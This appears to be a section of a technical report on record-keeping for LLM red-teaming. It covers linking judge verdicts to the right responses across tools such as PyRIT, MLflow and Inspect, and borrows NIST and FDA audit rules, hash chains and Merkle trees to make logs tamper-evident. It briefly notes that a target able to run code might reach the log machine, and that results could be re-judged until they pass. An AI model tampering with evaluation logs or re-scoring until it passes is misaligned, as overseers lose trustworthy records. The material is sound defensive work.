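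A configuration's hash changes with the grading prompt only if the configuration includes that prompt. An earlier PyRIT class, documented in Microsoft's *pyrit.score.ScorerIdentifier*, had fields for the judge's system prompt and user prompt templates. In the current design, each component builds its own identifier. If a custom judge's identifier omitted the grading prompt, its hash would be the same with G1 as with G2, and a search for verdicts from the faulty prompt would return all five.

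The current version ignores the stored component hash and recomputes it whenever it loads a configuration. Microsoft's earlier code sometimes kept the original hash, because the database could hold shortened values that would produce the wrong hash. If somebody alters a stored configuration, the recomputed hash will match the altered version, so auditors would need a copy of the original hash, saved elsewhere, to detect the change.

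A hash of the judged text can't replace an ordinary identifier, because identical refusals have the same hash. The tool described in OpenSearch's *Evaluation & Scoring* has a similar weakness, because it identifies a test case by a SHA-256 hash of the input unless the user supplies an identifier. If an attack rolled back and resent the same prompt, both attempts could get the same case identifier. Users can also link a result to a specific call, which would tell the attempts apart.

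### Attaching a verdict to a call

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions that define common field names for generative AI. These conventions include an evaluation event, which can hold a verdict and which Greptime (2026) dates to version 1.38. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* specifies that the event contains the name of the measure, a score, a label and an explanation. Where possible, the software should make the event a child of the span for the model call under evaluation. If the span's identifier isn't available, the software should record the provider's identifier for the response instead.

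In the running example, V4 would be a child of the target call that produced R4. This avoids the double counting that copied messages cause in PyRIT, because the copy of R1 in T1b has no target call of its own. The fallback is less reliable with caching, because the response identifier could lead to two branches if both received the same cached answer.

The event has no field for the judge's configuration, the judge's own call or the conversation. As in PyRIT, a verdict on all of T1b would have to be attached to one part of the conversation, in this case a single call. OpenTelemetry also makes recording message text optional, because the text often contains sensitive information, and allows tools to shorten it. A trace can therefore link a verdict to the right call but lack the text the judge scored.

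Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. They may still change, because in August they were marked as in development and had no official release. The event described here is from the documentation before the move, so a team should record which version it uses.

Some tools choose the span automatically. Future AGI's *OpenTelemetry Integration* describes an option that attaches scores to whichever span is active. This is convenient when a call is scored while its own span is active. But if a program scored R4 after opening the span for R5, R4's score of 0.9 would be attached to R5. Passing the judged call's identifier explicitly avoids this problem but takes slightly more code.

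Apache SkyWalking's *AI Evaluation* describes a monitoring tool that judges calls after they finish, so it can't depend on the active span. Each evaluation record contains the judged span's identifiers and the type of store that holds the span, since one installation can hold spans in more than one format. The recorded type stays the same if the administrator later changes the storage settings. Red-team records need the same precaution when a team moves them between tools, because an identifier is useful only if the reader knows which database it came from.

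### Traces, sessions and corrections

MLflow calls a verdict from a judge or a person "feedback". In MLflow's current code, every piece of feedback must name a trace, but the span within that trace is optional. If one trace covered the whole running example, a 0.9 without a span could belong to any of the five responses. MLflow also labels the source of feedback as code if the program doesn't supply one, so a language model's verdict could look like the output of a simple rule.

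MLflow offers two ways to change a verdict that somebody disagrees with. `update_assessment` changes the record in place. `override_feedback` creates a new verdict that points to the old one, and marks the old one as invalid but otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second is much better for an audit because it keeps both verdicts.

However, `override_feedback` always copies the old verdict's span, so it can correct a wrong score but not a wrong link. If V4 were attached to R5, the auditor would have to add new feedback to R4's span and then remove or invalidate the misplaced feedback.

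MLflow's `log_issue` function checks that every span cited as evidence in an issue report belongs to the trace. This catches invented or mistyped identifiers, but not a swap between R4 and R5 in the same trace.

MLflow groups a conversation's traces into a session, which is a tag that the developer sets on each trace, according to Databricks, whose platform includes MLflow. Databricks' *Evaluate conversations* explains that MLflow stores a whole-conversation verdict on the session's first trace so it stays in place as the conversation grows. TruLens attaches its conversation scores to the latest turn instead. An auditor who moves between the two tools could easily mistake a whole-conversation verdict for a judgment of the opening in MLflow or of the ending in TruLens.

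A verdict stored on the first trace doesn't show how much of the conversation existed when the judge scored it. If the attack later added a turn to T1b, the old verdict would seem to cover the new turn too. MLflow records when each assessment was created, so the auditor can compare that time with the times of the turns.

Sessions also work poorly for branching attacks. The target produced R1 once, and a trace has only one session tag, so R1's trace can belong to T1's session or T1b's but not both. If it belongs to T1's, T1b's session starts at the second exchange, and a verdict on that session might not account for the first.

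Langfuse, another tracing tool, lets users attach a score to a trace, to a single step within it (an observation) or to a session. But Langfuse's *How to evaluate sessions/conversations?* says its built-in language-model judges can't run on sessions, because Langfuse can't detect when a session has ended, and recommends running the judge on a trace instead. A whole-conversation verdict from such a judge may therefore appear under a single trace.

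### The smallest useful verdict record

None of these systems has every field an auditor needs, but together they suggest a short list. For the 0.9 in the running example, the record would be:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict identifier | V4 | Lets an auditor count each verdict once |
| Run identifier | The running example | Leads from a stray verdict to its run |
| Unit of judgment | One response | Separates a verdict on R4 from one on all of T1b |
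| Judged text | R4, in conversation T1b | Identifies the text and its branch |
| Hash of the judged text | SHA-256 of R4 | Reveals later edits |
| Judge call | J4 | Leads to the judge's input, output and time |
| Judge configuration | Hash of the settings, including G2 | Finds other verdicts with the same fault |
| Result | 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1, threshold 0.8 | Keeps the graded score and its meaning |
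| Replaced verdict | None | Preserves the history of corrections |

If a verdict covers a whole conversation, the judged text would be recorded as the conversation identifier and the last message covered. For a whole run, it would be recorded as a list of these pairs. The rationale doesn't need its own field, because it is in the output of the judge call. The configuration and the judge's input also have to be stored somewhere, since nobody can recover them from a hash.

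With these fields, software can check every link instead of a sample. For each verdict, it checks that the linked response appears in the judge's input and that the stored score matches the judge's output. If a fault attached V4 to R5, the first check would fail because J4's input contains R4. That check can't distinguish two responses with the same wording, and neither check shows whether the judge was right.

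Each record contains about seven identifiers, two hashes and their field names. It takes roughly one kilobyte, so the records for a tree attack with 400 verdicts would need less than half a megabyte. The judge's inputs can take much more space. Suppose a conversation has ten exchanges of 2,000 characters each, and a judge reads the whole conversation so far after each exchange. The conversation contains 20,000 characters, but the judge's ten inputs contain 55 exchanges in total, or 110,000 characters, not counting the grading instructions.

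To save space, a tool can store each message and grading prompt once and, for each judge call, keep only a list of the pieces used and a hash of the full input. An auditor can then rebuild the input and check it against the hash. If the hashes differ, the exact input is lost, and the cause may be the same fault the auditor is looking for. Text takes up so little space that most red teams should probably save the full input.

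Adding the record to existing software is likely to take more work than storing it. The software has to send the response's identifier to the judge with the text and return it with the score, through every retry, cache and batch. Souza and colleagues reduce this work with a wrapper around the model client that automatically saves each prompt, response and set of model settings. A similar wrapper could record J4, but the attack code would still have to supply the identifier of R4, because the wrapper receives only text.

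Writing records can also slow a program down. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes a system that holds provenance messages in memory and sends them in the background to interfere less with the main computation. If the program crashes, it could lose the messages still in memory. A red-team tool can limit the damage by saving each response before it calls the judge, so that a crash may lose the verdict but not the response.

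## Record-keeping practices from audit logs

A verdict record helps an auditor only if it survives unchanged. The people who run attacks can usually edit the database, software can overwrite a field, and a crash can erase part of a run. Computer security teams and drug manufacturers have long dealt with similar problems, and their rules for audit logs aim to keep records complete, made at the time of the event, traceable to whoever made them, and hard to alter unnoticed.

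### What an audit record must contain

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its control AU-3 lists six things that an audit record must establish. For the 0.9 in the running example, they could be:

| AU-3 requires | Possible entry for V4 |
|---|---|
| Type of event | A judge scored one response |
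| Time | When J4 returned its answer |
| Place | The machine that ran the attack and the server that ran the judge |
| Source | The attack program and its version |
| Outcome | J4 finished and returned 0.9 |
| Identities involved | The person who started the run, the judge's configuration, R4 and T1b |

AU-3 requires an audit record to identify the entities involved in an event, but not the role each one played. If J4 read P4 as context, a record that listed both R4 and P4 could satisfy AU-3, but an auditor couldn't tell which one the judge had scored. A red team therefore needs a separate field for the judged text, as in the minimal verdict record described earlier.

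NIST uses "outcome" for both whether an event succeeded and its specific results. A judge call that times out is a failed event, but it provides no evidence about the target. Storing the timeout as a score of 0 would make it look like a firm refusal.

NIST also warns that coarse timestamps can leave the order of events unclear. An attack that sends prompts in parallel can easily receive several verdicts within one second, so numbering the records is safer than relying on their times.

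### Five principles from drug manufacturing

In FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a guidance document on manufacturing practice, the US Food and Drug Administration sets out five principles for data, known as ALCOA. They carry over to verdicts fairly well:

- **Attributable.** Every verdict names the judge configuration that issued it, and every correction names a person. The FDA objects to shared logins because they don't identify an individual, and a red team that shares one account has the same problem.
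- **Legible.** A reader can understand the record. The FDA points out that the number 23 is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". A score of 0.9 is equally meaningless without its scale, which in promptfoo runs the other way.
- **Contemporaneous.** The software saves the verdict when the judge returns it, not at the end of the run.
- **Original or a true copy.** A copy preserves the content, the meaning and the metadata. A printed report that shows only the winning conversation is not a true copy of the run.
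- **Accurate.** The verdict points to the text that the judge scored.

The FDA also expects records to be complete. Laboratories that use chromatography, a method of separating the components of a sample, should save their data after every step. If they abort a test, they should log it and investigate why. For attack runs, this means saving the data after every target call and judge call, and keeping the records of runs that crashed.

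The FDA suggests that laboratories using blank forms issue them in numbered sets and account for every form afterwards. Numbering verdict records allows the same check. If a run's log skips from record 3 to record 5, an auditor knows that a record is missing, even without knowing what it contained.

Software faults can leave such gaps. Before version 0.3.277 of Inspect, interrupting an evaluation after scoring could drop the scored sample from the log. In version 0.3.286, UK AISI stopped agents' commands from bypassing transcript recording and made truncated logs raise an error instead of reading as empty. Other gaps are deliberate. Inspect's `retry_cleanup` setting removes the logs of earlier interrupted attempts, which saves space but deletes the kind of record the FDA wants laboratories to keep.

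### Chaining the records together

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. The program computes a hash for each record from the record itself and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. If the five records contain V1 to V5, h_5 depends on all of them. Suppose somebody later changes V4's score from 0.9 to 0.4. An auditor who saved h_5 when the run ended recomputes the chain from the stored records and gets a different value. If the auditor also saved h_3 and it still matches, the change must be in the fourth or fifth record.

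However, anybody who can edit the records can usually recompute the hashes too, so the chain is useful only if somebody keeps a copy of h_5 where the editor can't reach it. For example, a red team could send it to the client at the end of each run. Without a saved copy, somebody could also delete the last two records, and the remaining three would still form a valid chain.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, strengthen the chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine starts with a key that it shares with a trusted machine, and then repeats these steps:

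1. It encrypts the new entry and adds it to the hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the new end of the chain.
3. It hashes the current key to make the next one, and erases the current key.

An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the latest key, and can't use it to forge codes for earlier entries because nobody can run a hash backwards. The trusted machine can recompute every key from the first one and check the whole log. The program also writes a closing entry when it finishes. An intruder can't fake an earlier closing entry, so a shortened log doesn't pass for a complete one.

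The scheme can't protect entries written after the intruder takes control, and it detects deletion but doesn't prevent it. These limits matter in red teaming if the target can run code, because its commands might reach the machine that holds the log. NIST recommends storing audit records on a physically separate system for a similar reason. If the attack software sends each record to such a system immediately, the changing key adds little.

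### Merkle trees

To check one record against the end of a hash chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, use a Merkle tree instead, in which each hash covers the two hashes below it. Certificate Transparency uses a similar tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental internet protocol also known as RFC 9162, define how to build one. For the five verdicts, the calculation is:

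```
L1 = H(0, V1), and likewise L2 to L5
N12 = H(1, L1, L2)
N34 = H(1, L3, L4)
N1234 = H(1, N12, N34)
root = H(1, N1234, L5)
```

At each split, the left side takes the largest power of two smaller than the number of entries, which is four here. The 0 and 1 distinguish the two types of hash, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record.

Suppose an auditor has the root and wants proof that V4 is in the log. The log's operator sends V4 and three hashes: L3, N12 and L5. The auditor then works up the tree:

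1. Hash V4 to get L4.
2. Combine L3 and L4 to get N34.
3. Combine N12 and N34 to get N1234.
4. Combine N1234 and L5, and compare the result with the root.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million verdicts needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A hash chain would need half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes. In a test with 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach measured an average proof of 3,100 bytes, compared with 40 million hashes for a chain.

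A second type of proof shows that a log has only grown. If the auditor saved N1234, the root after four verdicts, the operator needs to send only L5. The auditor combines N1234 with L5 and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four verdicts are unchanged. For a million records, this proof takes at most 21 hashes.

The proof for V4 reveals none of the other records, only hashes. A developer could therefore show a regulator one verdict, and prove that it was in the original log, without disclosing the rest of the run. For most red teams, this matters more than the size of the proof, because they have few enough verdicts that an auditor can take the whole log. If V3's record were easy to guess, the regulator could test guesses against L3. Adding a long random value to each record prevents this.

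### Showing that no success is missing

An auditor may also want to check whether a list of successes is complete. Crosby and Wallach handle this by storing a summary value at every node of the tree and including it in the hashes. For red-team verdicts, the summary could be the highest score below that node, which would be 0.5 for N12, 0.9 for N34, and 0.4 for L5.

If the auditor asks for every verdict of at least 0.8, the operator must open N34 but can leave N12 closed, because no verdict under it scored above 0.5. The auditor can check that no closed part of the tree could contain a success. This would be a good safeguard when a developer tests its own model and publishes only selected transcripts. It still depends on the scores being right when they entered the log, and on somebody checking that the operator calculated the summaries correctly.

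A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. Each version would pass its own checks. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem outside their protocol and treat each log as a trusted third party. In Crosby and Wallach's approach, either auditors compare the roots they receive or the operator publishes each root where everyone can see it. A red team could publish the root in its report.

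### A log can preserve a wrong link

The most important limit of these methods is that they detect only changes made after the program writes a record. If a fault attaches V4 to R5 before the program computes the hash, the chain preserves the wrong link, and every later check succeeds. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), a post to a cryptography mailing list, passes on a message in which Kelsey made a similar point, that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". An ordinary software bug on that machine causes the same problem.

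Many of the faults described in earlier sections happen before logging or outside the log altogether:

| Fault | Would a hash chain reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes V4's score a month later | Yes, if an auditor saved a later hash |
| An agent edits R4 in memory after the judge has read it | Only if the software hashed R4 before the edit |
| The software attaches V4 to R5 when saving it | No |
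| The judge scores the attacker's prompt instead of R4 | No |
| A viewer displays V4 beside R5 | No, because the stored record is correct |

Certificate Transparency has the same limit. Its logs don't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, but a website's owner can watch them and notice a certificate they never requested. Nobody has an equivalent interest in one particular verdict. The closest substitute is the automatic check described earlier, which compares each link with the judge's recorded input. The software should run this check before it adds the verdict to the chain, so that the chain protects a link that has already passed.

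Most red teams need correct identifiers and saved judge inputs more urgently than hash chains. Any team can misattribute a verdict by accident, but deliberate tampering matters mainly when somebody has a reason to hide a result. A hash chain makes sense when a developer's release decision or a contractor's payment depends on the verdicts.

### Correcting a verdict without erasing it

An auditor who finds V4 attached to R5 shouldn't edit V4. The correction should be a new entry that names its author, reason and time, and leaves the old one readable:

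| Field | Original entry | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | V4 | V6 |
| Judged text | R5, in T2 | R4, in T1b |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Author | Judge call J4 | The auditor, by name |
| Time | When J4 finished | When the auditor made the correction |
| Reason | None | J4's input contains R4, not R5 |
| Replaces | None | V4 |

The summary then has to count V6 and ignore V4. Counting both would give the run six verdicts and two successes. Petri 2 applied the same principle to conversations with its append-only event log.

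The FDA's rules for laboratory results are similar. A manufacturer may exclude an invalid result from its decision about a batch of drugs, but only with a documented scientific justification. The original result stays in the batch record, along with the report of the investigation. When a laboratory reprocesses chromatography data, it has to keep every result, not just the last.

These rules also make it harder to repeat a test until it gives the desired answer, which the FDA calls "testing into compliance". Red teams could do this by re-judging a harmful response until the judge passes it. A judge that misses 15% of violations would have a 56% chance of passing such a response at least once in five attempts, if its errors were independent. If the log contains all five verdicts, an auditor can see that the other four disagreed with the one in the report.

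When a user edits a score in Inspect, the log marks the fields they left alone as "UNCHANGED". Until version 0.3.286, released on 28 October 2026, a bug could make a cleared field read back as "UNCHANGED" too. If an auditor cleared the explanation for V4 after deciding that it described the wrong response, a later reader could think the auditor had reviewed the explanation and kept it. If an edit in an older log seems to change nothing, it is worth comparing the score before and after the edit.

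Prisma AIRS, a commercial security product with a red-teaming tool, has a more visible process for correcting verdicts. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Override Attack Success Status*, a user can read the judge's reasoning and mark a conversation as compromised or safe, mark all conversations at once, or revert all changes. An audit trail records who made each correction and when, which meets two of the requirements.

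The trail also contains the judge's verdict "or updated verdict (if manually overridden)". It's unclear from this wording whether the original verdict stays in the trail after an override, and the documented contents don't include a reason for the change. A reason matters most when someone uses the option to mark everything as safe, because that one decision could reverse hundreds of verdicts. Teams should probably export the results before overriding any verdicts and keep their own record of the reasons.

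Overrides change the summary only after the user saves them and selects "Re-evaluate Score", which recalculates the success rate and the risk score. Until then, the success rate may not match the verdicts. Palo Alto Networks recommends finishing all the overrides first to avoid repeated recalculations. The new report may differ from one downloaded earlier, so each report should carry the date of its last recalculation.

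### Who may read the records

Keeping all transcripts conflicts with limiting access to them. The transcript of a successful attack may contain working instructions for something dangerous, and transcripts from a test of a deployed chatbot may contain customers' personal information. NIST asks organisations to consider how audit records can reveal information about individuals, especially when the records include what people typed, and to leave out personal details they don't need.

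A red team can split the log so that verdicts, identifiers and hashes are widely readable while the transcripts are not. The judge's rationale belongs with the transcripts, because it often quotes the response. An auditor without access to the transcripts could still check the number of successes, the judge's configuration and the hash chain, but couldn't tell whether verdict V4 describes response R4.

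Schneier and Kelsey build this division into their log. Each entry has a type and its own encryption key, and the trusted machine gives each reader keys only to entries of the types they may see. The hash chain covers the encrypted text, so a reader can check the whole log for alterations, including entries they can't read. For an attack run, the types could be verdicts, target conversations and attacker transcripts.

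People who can read the records shouldn't be able to change them just because they have read access. The FDA recommends that system administrators, who can alter files, be independent of the people responsible for the content. NIST offers a stricter option for deletion, requiring approval from two authorised people. In a small red team, the person who runs the attacks often also administers the database, so someone outside the team may have to hold the backup.

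Records also need protection when they leave the original system. NIST describes a chain of custody as a record of who handled the evidence, when they collected or transferred it, and why. A team that moves results from PyRIT to another tool could record this information with a hash of the exported file. If a verdict later appeared beside the wrong conversation, an auditor could compare the exported file with the imported records to check whether the import caused the error.

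### What to keep when the text must go

NIST lets each organisation decide how long to keep audit records, subject to applicable law. It expects organisations to keep them until they are no longer needed for administrative, legal, audit or other operational purposes. For a red team, that should usually mean keeping them for at least as long as anybody relies on the published success rate.

To keep old records readable, NIST suggests converting them to newer formats and keeping the documentation that explains them. But conversion can lose data. Before version 0.3.278, one of Inspect's conversion options dropped the error messages from the logs of failed evaluations. Conversion also changes a file's hash, even when it preserves all the content, so the team should keep the original file as well as the converted one.

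Sometimes a team has to delete a transcript, for example because it contains personal information. If the hash chain covers the full text, deleting R4 makes it impossible to recompute the chain. To avoid this, the team can put only R4's hash in the chained record and store the text elsewhere. It can then delete the text and add an entry recording who deleted it, when and why.

The remaining hash only lets an auditor confirm that a copy of R4 produced later is the text the verdict was about. Without a copy, nobody can re-judge the response or check the link against the judge's rationale, so it makes sense to have a second reviewer check the verdict before the deletion and log the result. If R4 is short or predictable, the team should add a random value before hashing, as in the Merkle tree, and store that value secretly so that it can verify a copy later.

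Finding every copy of a response can be difficult. In the running example, R1's text is in T1, T1b and the input to J1. It is probably also in A1 and A1b, because the attacker model receives the target's responses as feedback. A tool that saves the full input of each model call also stores copies with the calls that produced R3 and R4. The list of conversations from the audit procedure is a good place to start, but it doesn't cover backups or exports.

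Encryption can make deletion easier. If the team encrypts every stored copy of R1 with a key used only for R1, destroying that key makes all the copies unreadable. Schneier and Kelsey's log can't do this for a single entry, because the trusted machine can derive all the keys from the first key. A team that expects to delete individual transcripts would need a separate random key for each.

Crosby and Wallach propose a way to delete records from the tree itself while proving that nobody removed a record the rules require. The operator deletes parts of the tree that contain no required records and keeps a hash and a summary value for each deleted part. In a test on four million events, keeping only the events from one computer removed 98.1% of the events and 95.1% of the tree's nodes.

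A red team should not use the same method to delete verdicts below 0.8, because it needs the failures to calculate the success rate, and some of them may be harmful responses that the judge missed. Verdict records are small and contain little sensitive text once the rationales are stored separately, so a team under pressure to delete data should normally keep every verdict and delete only the transcripts.
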